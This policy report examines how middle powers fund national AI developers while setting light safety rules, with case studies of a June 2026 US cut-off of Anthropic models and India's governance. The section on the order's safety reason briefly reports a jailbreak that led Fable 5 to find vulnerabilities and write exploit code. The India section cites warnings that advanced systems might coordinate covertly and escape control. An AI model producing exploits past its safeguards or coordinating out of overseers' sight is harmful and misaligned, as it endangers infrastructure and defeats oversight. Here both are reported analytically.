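# Middle powers, light AI rules and national model developers: the cost to safety

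## What governments trade for a national AI developer

Many governments outside the United States and China now pay companies, universities and state laboratories to build general-purpose AI models at home. These models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, learn from very large amounts of text and other data to perform a wide range of tasks. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest ones. India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have all backed domestic developers, and most of these governments have placed few enforceable safety duties on those developers.

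Politicians often defend the two policies together, as an exchange of lighter rules for a domestic industry. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) recounts how France, Germany and Italy argued during the European Union's AI Act negotiations in late 2023 that regulation that stands alone or holds back innovation could badly damage a nation's chances in AI. The trade-off may be weaker than this argument suggests. A government can fund a developer without relaxing any rules, and a developer can neglect safety even under strict rules or take it seriously without any.

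In AI policy, a middle power is a country that cannot match the United States or China in AI but can influence how others build, use or govern it. The policy institute Chatham House uses much the same definition in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a middle power as a country that hosts no developer of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Two countries come close to being excluded by this definition because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, though with less computation than the paper requires of a frontier developer.

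A national developer is a company, university or state laboratory that a government backs to build models in its own country. A national model is a general-purpose model from such a developer. Officials usually call it a "sovereign model".

### Why governments want their own models

The stated aim is AI sovereignty: a state's ability to obtain, run and control the AI it depends on without another state's permission. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated computing power, according to Gazzane of the World Economic Forum (2026) in *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?*

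Many of these strategies reflect a fear of depending on foreign suppliers. Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models might become too costly or inaccessible, or change abruptly. The fear became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, as *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes. Governments also worry about data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House reports growing concern about it even among US allies. Israel and the United Kingdom also cite military reasons.

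Other reasons are economic and cultural. Japan hopes AI will raise productivity as its workforce shrinks, and India wants AI for health care, farming and its many languages. Singapore's SEA-LION project covers 11 Southeast Asian languages that English-centred models serve less well. Chavez gives a small example of what is at stake for Taiwan. In 2023, a model from the island's own national academy gave the date of China's National Day when asked for the date of National Day.

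How much of a model a state needs to build itself depends on which of these reasons matters most to it. A state that cares mainly about language can adapt a foreign model that is free to download, as Singapore did when it built the second version of SEA-LION on Llama 3, from the American company Meta. A state that fears being cut off from foreign AI has more reason to train a model from scratch, though it will probably still buy American chips. Chatham House concludes that even the two superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, likewise finds that no country can separate entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on.

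Chatham House therefore recommends four more modest strategies.

- Specialise: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The strategy requires a good guess about future technology, and a foreign buyer can undo it, as Google did when it bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
- Align: commit to one superpower in return for access. The United Arab Emirates did so by joining Stargate, the American data-centre programme. An aligned state is exposed if its patron's priorities change, and it may have to accept the patron's standards and regulations.
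- Share: pool computing power, research and bargaining strength with other states, as the EU does. Members must trust one another and keep to what they agree.
- Hedge: combine several foreign suppliers with domestic capacity in a few critical areas. Japan and Singapore can afford this. It takes a great deal of technical skill and may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels at once.

Chatham House does not expect any of the four to deliver full sovereignty. It does not recommend light AI rules for any of them, and its advice on sharing suggests the opposite approach, since it urges partner states to harmonise their regulatory frameworks.

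### What the state provides

Governments support national developers with chips, money, data and contracts. Chips perform the arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In 2024 France put about $44 million into the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, adding some 1,500 AI chips. Noetra, the developer that a Japanese state agency selected to build models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 newer chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

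Direct government funding varies widely. Taiwan started its TAIDE model with $7.4 million and Singapore gave SEA-LION about $52 million, while France and Germany supported the 2023 financing rounds of two private companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Taiwan also supplied TAIDE with government and media text. A state can help with data more cheaply through a training-data exception, a copyright rule that lets developers copy works to train models without the owners' permission.

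Procurement may be the most powerful tool governments have for supporting a national AI developer. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. The EU's July 2026 tender for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, offers up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

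Most early national models were open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns a question into an answer. Releasing a model this way spreads a national language cheaply, gives local firms a substitute if foreign services disappear, and earns the sponsor some influence abroad. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and can retrain the model itself. The developer cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded, so a safety duty that begins after release comes too late to control most of what users do with the model.

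### What the state gives up

A binding rule is a legal duty that a regulator can enforce with orders or fines. Soft law consists of guidelines and codes that a developer can ignore without legal penalty. The distinction is less clear in practice. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

A government can choose not to write a binding rule, or it can lighten one by repealing it, postponing its start, or allowing a grace period, during which the law is in force but the regulator does not investigate or fine. It can also set a high compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law imposes extra safety duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". California's law on frontier models sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. If a legislature sets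 the threshold above what any domestic developer can afford, the extra duties apply to no domestic developer, unless the law also lets officials designate a model by other criteria, as the EU and South Korea do.

Several governments have created an AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and Germany decided in June 2026 to create one (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). An institute may lack the power to make companies fix the faults it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Eleven middle-power jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but Schwab and colleagues found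 that only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

### Three safety costs

"Safety cost" can mean three different things here, and a country may incur one without the others.

National models may have weaker safeguards than foreign ones. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to get harmful output from a model that succeed. A fair test would run the same attacks, in both English and the local language, on national models and on foreign models of similar size. Even a clear gap would not show that light rules caused it, because a small team with little money may produce weak safeguards under any law. Stronger evidence would be that developers under binding duties build better safeguards than comparable developers without them.

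*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of 10 frontier and 27 local models, found that the local models appeared safe because they failed to generate proper answers, not because they refused. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who chase the claim that a national model serves its own people best may underrate safety. How much any weakness matters depends on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the risk that a release adds to what existing models already pose. If a stronger model with removable safeguards is already free to download, a weaker national one may add little risk.

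The policy may also push frontier developers to hurry. Bengio and colleagues define a race to the bottom as competition that drives actors to reduce safety precautions, quality standards or oversight step by step. Evidence of this effect would be an American or Chinese developer that shortened its testing or released a model early because of a middle power's national developer, and not merely because of its usual competitors. A middle power whose own models are far behind can still speed up the race indirectly, by investing in American laboratories and hosting their data centres. The strength of the pressure will depend partly on the speed of frontier progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, two variables that Winter-Levy and co-authors single out.

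Lastly, governments can lose the ability to agree on common rules. A government may oppose, weaken or leave an international commitment to protect its national developer, and the best evidence would be a record of a government doing so for that reason. Differences between countries' rules are weaker evidence. Schwab and colleagues found that instruments from the Emirates, India, the EU and the Australian state of New South Wales describe the danger of people losing control of an AI system in four different ways, with no common threshold, but this finding doesn't link the differences to national developers. Differing rules also allow regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to wherever the rules on it are weakest. Evidence of this would be actual moves of training or release. Joint work between governments would be evidence that they can still cooperate. France, Japan, South Korea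 and Singapore all belong to the international network of safety institutes, whose members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

### Four questions for each country

The same four questions apply to every government that backs a national developer: what rule it gave up, what it paid, what models it got, and which safety duties remain.

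Several countries had no AI rules to ease, so the common word "easing" is often wrong. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. Sixteen address at least three of four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and Japan covers all four subjects without any. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper is inconsistent about the Korean provision, because its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.) The 22 percent figure measures the share of provisions that are binding and is a poor guide to how strict any single duty is.

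A government that never passed an AI law gave up, at most, a rule it might have written. The evidence that it did so comes from abandoned drafts and ministers' own explanations, and is weaker than a repeal would be. Chile's AI bill, for example, has been before the legislature since 2024, and experts there expect it to go no further in its present form. But academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at the hearings, so if the bill stalls, a wish to protect a national developer would be only one possible explanation.

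Payments need similar care, because announced sums tend to exceed actual spending. In February 2025 the EU announced €20 billion for gigafactories, but the tender 17 months later offered only half that in public money and relied on private investors for the rest. A model may be called national whether its developer trained it from scratch or adapted it from Llama, although the state has bought quite different abilities in each case.

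The remaining duties often come from outside AI law and tend to fall on those who sell or use a model. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to the state to test their systems before release and again after a major update. In the Emirates, central bank guidance calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. A developer that sells to neither the Japanese state nor banks in the Emirates can avoid both duties.

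## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

Until June 2026, the fear of being cut off from foreign AI was based mostly on hypothetical cases. That month the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to keep its two strongest models from all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

### From wider access to a ban

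In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these organisations work in power, water, health care and communications. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists 14 of the countries, including France, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU also received an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

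On 9 June Anthropic released two models that share the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Techzine reports that some Glasswing organisations kept the older Mythos Preview.

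Officials restored access in stages. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Reddie (2026), they cleared Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", all of them American. The clearance also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, so for a few days a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model while the French government could not. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with US officials to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

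OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also faced limits. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but opened it only to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview was confined to the United States, according to the headline of AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that US officials had requested the limit, and it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". It released the model publicly on 9 July.

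Anthropic was under a formal order, whereas OpenAI had agreed to a request. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official insisted that "No such permission is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of new models. The legal difference mattered little to foreign customers, who had to wait in both cases until US officials were satisfied.

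### The safety reason for the order

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also urged the government to drop the curbs, arguing that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on their rivals.

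The order led Anthropic to add one extra safeguard, a new classifier, which is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic found that it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The ban's scope was poorly matched to its safety rationale. A jailbreak works equally well for American attackers, whom the order did not mention. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the ban to all foreigners. The essay also questions whether answering a question over the internet counts as an "export", because the user never receives the model's parameters. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress in July that the order had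 not gone through interagency review.

Safety work in allied countries suffered too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order then shut out foreign institutes as well. Chatham House argues that excluding them weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared emergency. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Those promises did not cover allied institutes, which still depend on the company's goodwill and now have reason to worry that the US could withhold its consent.

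Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. The June order was a secret letter to one company, so it is weak evidence of how a proper licensing law would treat foreign users.

### What governments said

The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called national AI capability the central question for defence, and that Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building a competitive industry.

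Tugendhat's complaint comes closest to the supposed bargain, in which a country accepts lighter AI rules to gain a domestic industry. But Britain's safety institute cannot compel companies to hand over their models, so weakening it would do little to reduce the burden on a British developer.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes him as saying, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation." But he added that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify, and he compared relying on a single AI provider to the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis.

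G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). In a joint statement, the leaders asked officials and experts to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron had separately promoted a joint French and Indian AI effort, and a German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with other middle powers.

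### What governments did

France acted fastest. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the country would adopt a model based on technology from the French developer Mistral. The domestic intelligence service had also chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American data firm Palantir. According to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), Lecornu tied the policy to the events of the previous days, saying that France could not rely on the goodwill of certain partners for its models. But governments rarely choose a supplier in four days, so officials had probably prepared at least part of this earlier. Becoming a customer of an existing developer is also a smaller step than starting a new model programme.

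Britain announced more support for its AI companies later in the year. At the end of August it opened a £100 million competition for British AI companies to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). In December it named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI developers (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The timing fits a reaction to the cut-off, but Britain already had a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in June, and the new spending could have been a continuation of that policy. Tools for public services would also do little to replace lost access to a frontier model.

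Several of the largest plans predated the order. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and aims to triple EU data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but the Commission had not settled how to finance it. The EU's gigafactory tender in July also carried out an earlier plan. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin 2026) reports that in Britain the company Cosine had recruited BT, HSBC, BAE and others by 8 June for a planned frontier model called Lumen Sovereign. *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix 2026) notes that the EU and Canada were willing to spend billions on domestic AI before the ban.

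The cut-off therefore gave governments a strong new justification for policies that many of them already had. There is less evidence that it caused new spending or programmes. None of the French or British measures announced after 12 June removed or delayed a safety rule.

### A national model as insurance

The case for a national developer became stronger in June, when allied governments learned that a close relationship with the United States would not guarantee them an exemption, or even a day's notice. Aligning with one superpower in return for access now looks riskier. Officials can also easily use the same legal instrument again, because they can send a confidential letter to a single company, although a court might yet find that they lack the authority.

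The direct loss was fairly small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable, and it returned in less than three weeks. Anthropic's older models worked throughout. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that hospitals had lost a model they were piloting, but no hospital could have come to rely heavily on it in three days. The risk worth insuring against is a longer ban that also covers older models already in daily use.

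Suppose such a ban has a yearly probability *p* and would cause a country with no backup a loss *L*. A national model that prevents a share *r* of that loss is worth *p* × *r* × *L* a year as insurance. If a cheaper backup prevents a share *s*, the national model adds only *p* × (*r* − *s*) × *L*, which must exceed its extra cost to justify choosing it as insurance. A national developer may also bring jobs, skills or better service in local languages, but those benefits are separate from its value as insurance.

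The values of *r* and *s* depend on how far frontier models are ahead of cheap substitutes, which Winter-Levy and co-authors call the "frontier premium". A weak national model adds little whether this lead is large or small. If the lead is large, a national model well behind the frontier replaces little of what a country has lost. Mistral's models lagged their American rivals in June, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If the lead is small, a freely available model will do much of the same work at far lower cost.

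A national model near the frontier, like the one South Korea plans to build, would protect a country better against a cut-off but would cost far more. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. She told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models and form alliances with like-minded countries.

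A second foreign supplier is a cheaper backup, but it should not be American, because US officials also limited OpenAI's new model within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. Canada's Cohere reported strong interest from abroad after the ban. A security executive cited by Tom's Hardware said companies also rushed to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models. *Sovereign AI is no longer a nice to have* (Liu, 2026) recommends open-source models as a way to diversify.

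Open-weight models are attractive here because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But an organisation that replaces Fable 5 with an open-weight model gives up Anthropic's safety classifiers and monitoring, and may install nothing in their place. It also has no guarantee that the new model's developer will release the next version openly.

All of these backups need chips. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, points out that before June, US export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures Nolan cites from the research group Epoch AI. A country that trains its own model on American chips would keep the model if sales stopped but would struggle to train a successor.

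The insurance argument is strongest for defence and intelligence agencies, which may refuse to use a Chinese model, or any model a foreign company can switch off, in classified systems. It also supports having a few strong developers outside the United States and China, possibly with shared funding, because Mistral or Cohere can be the second supplier for many other countries. It is a much weaker argument for every middle power having its own developer.

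The probability of another ban is hard to judge. US officials reversed the order quickly, and Macron's commercial argument gives them a reason for restraint. Winter-Levy and co-authors expect tighter restrictions if progress accelerates and models gain stronger cyber and military abilities. They suggest that some middle powers may then do best to control a part of the supply chain that American developers need.

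A government can pay for a backup model and still require its developer to test it, so none of this implies that safety rules should be light. Testing matters because hospitals and power companies would have to switch to the backup at short notice during a cut-off, with little time to find its faults.

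## India: no AI law and subsidised national models

India has no AI law, and until mid-2026 its government argued that it did not need one. The government also pays for computing power so that start-ups and universities can train models in India. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, runs both policies. In June 2026 he changed his position and called for a law, but by early December his ministry had not published a proposal.

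### The permission rule of March 2024

India plainly gave up only one rule, two weeks after issuing it. On 1 March 2024, Vaishnaw's ministry sent online platforms an advisory requiring companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were still under test or otherwise unreliable. Companies also had to warn users that the models' answers might be wrong. The advisory followed a political row over an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

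Start-up founders and investors objected at once. Within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms needed permission. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that kept the warning label and dropped the permission requirement.

Between the two versions, on 7 March, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the programme that now subsidises Indian developers. The details of the withdrawal give little support to the idea that India gave up stricter rules to build a domestic industry, though the dates fit it. Chandrasekhar had already exempted start-ups, so the withdrawal mainly helped large platforms, most of them foreign. It also removed little protection, because the ministry had never defined an under-tested model or named a test that would earn permission. The advisory was not a statute and drew its force from the Information Technology Act of 2000,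 under which a platform that neglects its duties can lose its immunity for what users post.

The ministry still uses that threat to influence launches. In mid-2026 it gave WhatsApp three days to explain why its new usernames should not lead to action under the Act, and asked the company to delay the feature in India until officials had finished consulting (Nadkarni 2026, in the July *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). India is therefore less permissive than its lack of an AI law suggests. But officials were worried about fraud in this case, and they have no comparable routine for AI models with dangerous abilities.

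### What the 2025 guidelines ask for

On 5 November 2025 the ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee it had appointed in July. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It preferred to regulate the uses of AI, rather than the underlying technology, through existing bodies such as the central bank for finance.

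The guidelines are based on seven principles, which the committee calls sutras. Most concern familiar aims such as fairness, accountability and human control. The third, "Innovation over Restraint", ranks responsible innovation above caution when all else is equal.

The committee asks companies to obey existing Indian law, adopt voluntary safety frameworks, publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain. Only obeying existing law is compulsory for every developer. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's explainer, concedes that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". The committee also advises regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", although it expects some baseline measures to become mandatory as the industry matures.

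In the guidelines, the committee warns that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols and cause a "disruptive loss of control". It recommends audit trails, human checks at critical decision points and a national database of AI incidents. These recommendations are not binding, and no Indian developer has a general legal duty to find out before release whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

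Three bodies are supposed to put the guidelines into practice. The AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates policy across ministries, began work in April 2026 (NeGD, *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*). A committee of academics, industry specialists and policy experts advises it (News On AIR, *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*, 2026).

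The third body, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, predates the guidelines. In Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, Vaishnaw calls it a "virtual network" of institutions. It carries out research, drafts standards and tests systems, while enforcement stays with the sector regulators. Nadkarni's August 2026 *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that by late July 2026 the Mission was supporting 13 responsible AI projects on subjects such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Most of these subjects have little to do with the abilities that worried American officials in June.

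The government set up the institute under the IndiaAI Mission, which is run by IndiaAI, a division of the IT ministry. The same ministry therefore drafts the rules, funds the developers and oversees the body that would test their models. A damaging test result would reflect badly on the ministry's own investment.

### Subsidised chips

The Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.25 billion at the March 2024 exchange rate. Much of the effort goes into AI chips (GPUs). Fourteen companies have won bids to supply chips from manufacturers including Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The programme makes computing cheaper, but it doesn't protect India from a US ban on chip exports, because all five of those manufacturers are American.

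The government first aimed for 10,000 GPUs and had 38,231 by the end of August 2025. In February 2026, Vaishnaw promised that another 20,000 would arrive within weeks (Digital India, *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*, 2026), and the official explainer gives a target of 100,000. In October he was still seeking suppliers for 10,000 more (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). It is unclear how many of the chips promised in February had arrived by then.

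Users pay ₹65 per GPU hour for this capacity, according to Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance*. In Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, puts the price at about $0.65, roughly a quarter of the $2.50 to $3 he gives for compute abroad.

Demand may be weaker than the size of the pool suggests. In July the government reported that it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which 38,000 GPUs running continuously would supply in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the biggest training runs, because the start-up Sarvam alone reportedly received 4,096 GPUs for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. But the government now offers to guarantee use of the chips for up to five years, and Business Standard expects suppliers to sell capacity to foreign firms as well.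 Both suggest that suppliers are not counting on Indian customers alone.

### How the state picks developers

Companies and universities that want to build a national model apply through calls for proposals. The government supported four start-ups in the first phase. According to the government's guidelines, each can receive support for up to 25 percent of its computing costs, with 40 percent of that support as a grant and 60 percent as equity. A start-up with a computing bill of ₹100 crore could receive up to ₹25 crore, of which ₹10 crore would be a grant and the government would invest ₹15 crore for a stake in the company.

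The list has grown quickly. Digital India counted 12 companies working on foundation (general-purpose) models. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw announced that India had launched 12 such models against an original target of two, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July the government reported 20 selected proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. These totals measure how widely the state has spread its support, but they are a poor guide to what the models can do.

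The best-known developer is Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru. It presented two language models at the summit, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and later released both as open-weight models. Sarvam trained them from scratch, unlike national models that adapt Llama or another foreign system. Officials had planned to launch a national language model by the end of 2025, so the programme ran only slightly late.

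BharatGen is a consortium of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages. Other recipients include Soket, Gnani, Gan AI and the large IT company Tech Mahindra.

Sarvam's larger model would probably escape the extra duties of the EU AI Act even if India copied them. A common estimate of training compute is

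*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. With all 105 billion parameters in use, a model would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sarvam's design uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token, so it would need far more text than that. An Indian law that relied on the EU's threshold alone would therefore place its heaviest duties on foreign developers.

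### Whether the subsidy requires safety tests

The terms in the guidelines are financial and specify how much of the computing bill the state will cover and in what form. They do not mention a safety test that a developer must pass before it receives the money or releases the model, though individual contracts may require one. The committee does recommend giving developers access to computing power and test data for safety evaluations, but this would not require them to run any.

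The ministry decides who receives the chips, so it could make testing a condition without waiting for parliament. This would suit India's circumstances because it would reach small developers that fall below any likely compute threshold, and it could apply before an open-weight release. In October Vaishnaw announced that the government would draw up a list of approved companies to bid for AI projects in central and state departments. The government could also use that list to require tests.

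### The binding rules

India regulates AI-generated media much more firmly. On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms to cover "synthetically generated information", and the changes took effect ten days later, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results and embed data that helps to trace their origin. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government. Khaitan & Co also reports that the ministry proposed further changes to the rules in March.

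These duties cover what a service produces or spreads, but not what else a model can do. A chatbot that explained in plain text how to break into a power company's network would not breach the labelling rules.

The central bank has come closer to regulating dangerous capabilities. In early June 2026 it gave banks and other financial firms until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyberattacks using frontier AI. According to Nadkarni, a deputy governor confirmed that regulators were discussing Mythos-class models. Later that month the central bank published draft guidance on the risks of models that banks use, including AI systems bought from outside suppliers. Indian banks must therefore prepare for powerful AI, but the companies that build it have no matching duty to limit the danger.

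The committee wanted an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", which helps to explain the difference. There is already plenty of such evidence for deepfakes, which harm women in particular, but there is none for a model that might one day cause a disaster until the disaster happens or someone tests the model for the relevant ability. A government that waits for evidence of harm and requires no tests will tend to regulate frequent harms and miss rare, severe ones.

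### Paying for training data

India may end up stricter than many countries on copyright. The guidelines favoured a training-data exception balanced by protections for copyright holders. But the commerce ministry's committee on AI and copyright proposed a compulsory licence in its first working paper, published in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained, and the copyright owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties on the revenue from their AI systems. A government-appointed body would set the rates, and a central organisation would distribute the money.

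The licence would spare a small Indian developer from negotiating with thousands of publishers, but it would add a cost that developers in countries with a free exception do not pay. This suggests that India does not always side with its developers. However, the proposal does not address the safety risks of dangerous AI abilities, and it has stalled. The committee planned a second paper for February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

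On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. It found, provisionally, that the existing fair dealing exception covered storing ANI's articles for training. The committee behind the guidelines had doubted that the exception covered commercial training. If the court keeps to its view, developers will have less reason to accept a paid licence.

### The case for relying on existing law

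The government argues that most harms from AI are old offences committed with a new tool. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation with a deepfake, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers training on personal data without consent. The government also argues that sector regulators understand banks or hospitals better than a new AI authority would, and that heavy rules could burden an industry that is still forming.

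Vaishnaw also objected to legislation more broadly. He argued that many countries believe a law will ensure safety, whereas India takes what he calls a "techno-legal" approach, which relies partly on technical tools such as deepfake detectors. "Whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation," he said in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*. This is strong evidence that the government chose light rules deliberately to help the industry, but it doesn't show that the choice worked, because Sarvam and BharatGen also received public support and would have needed a great deal of computing power under any law.

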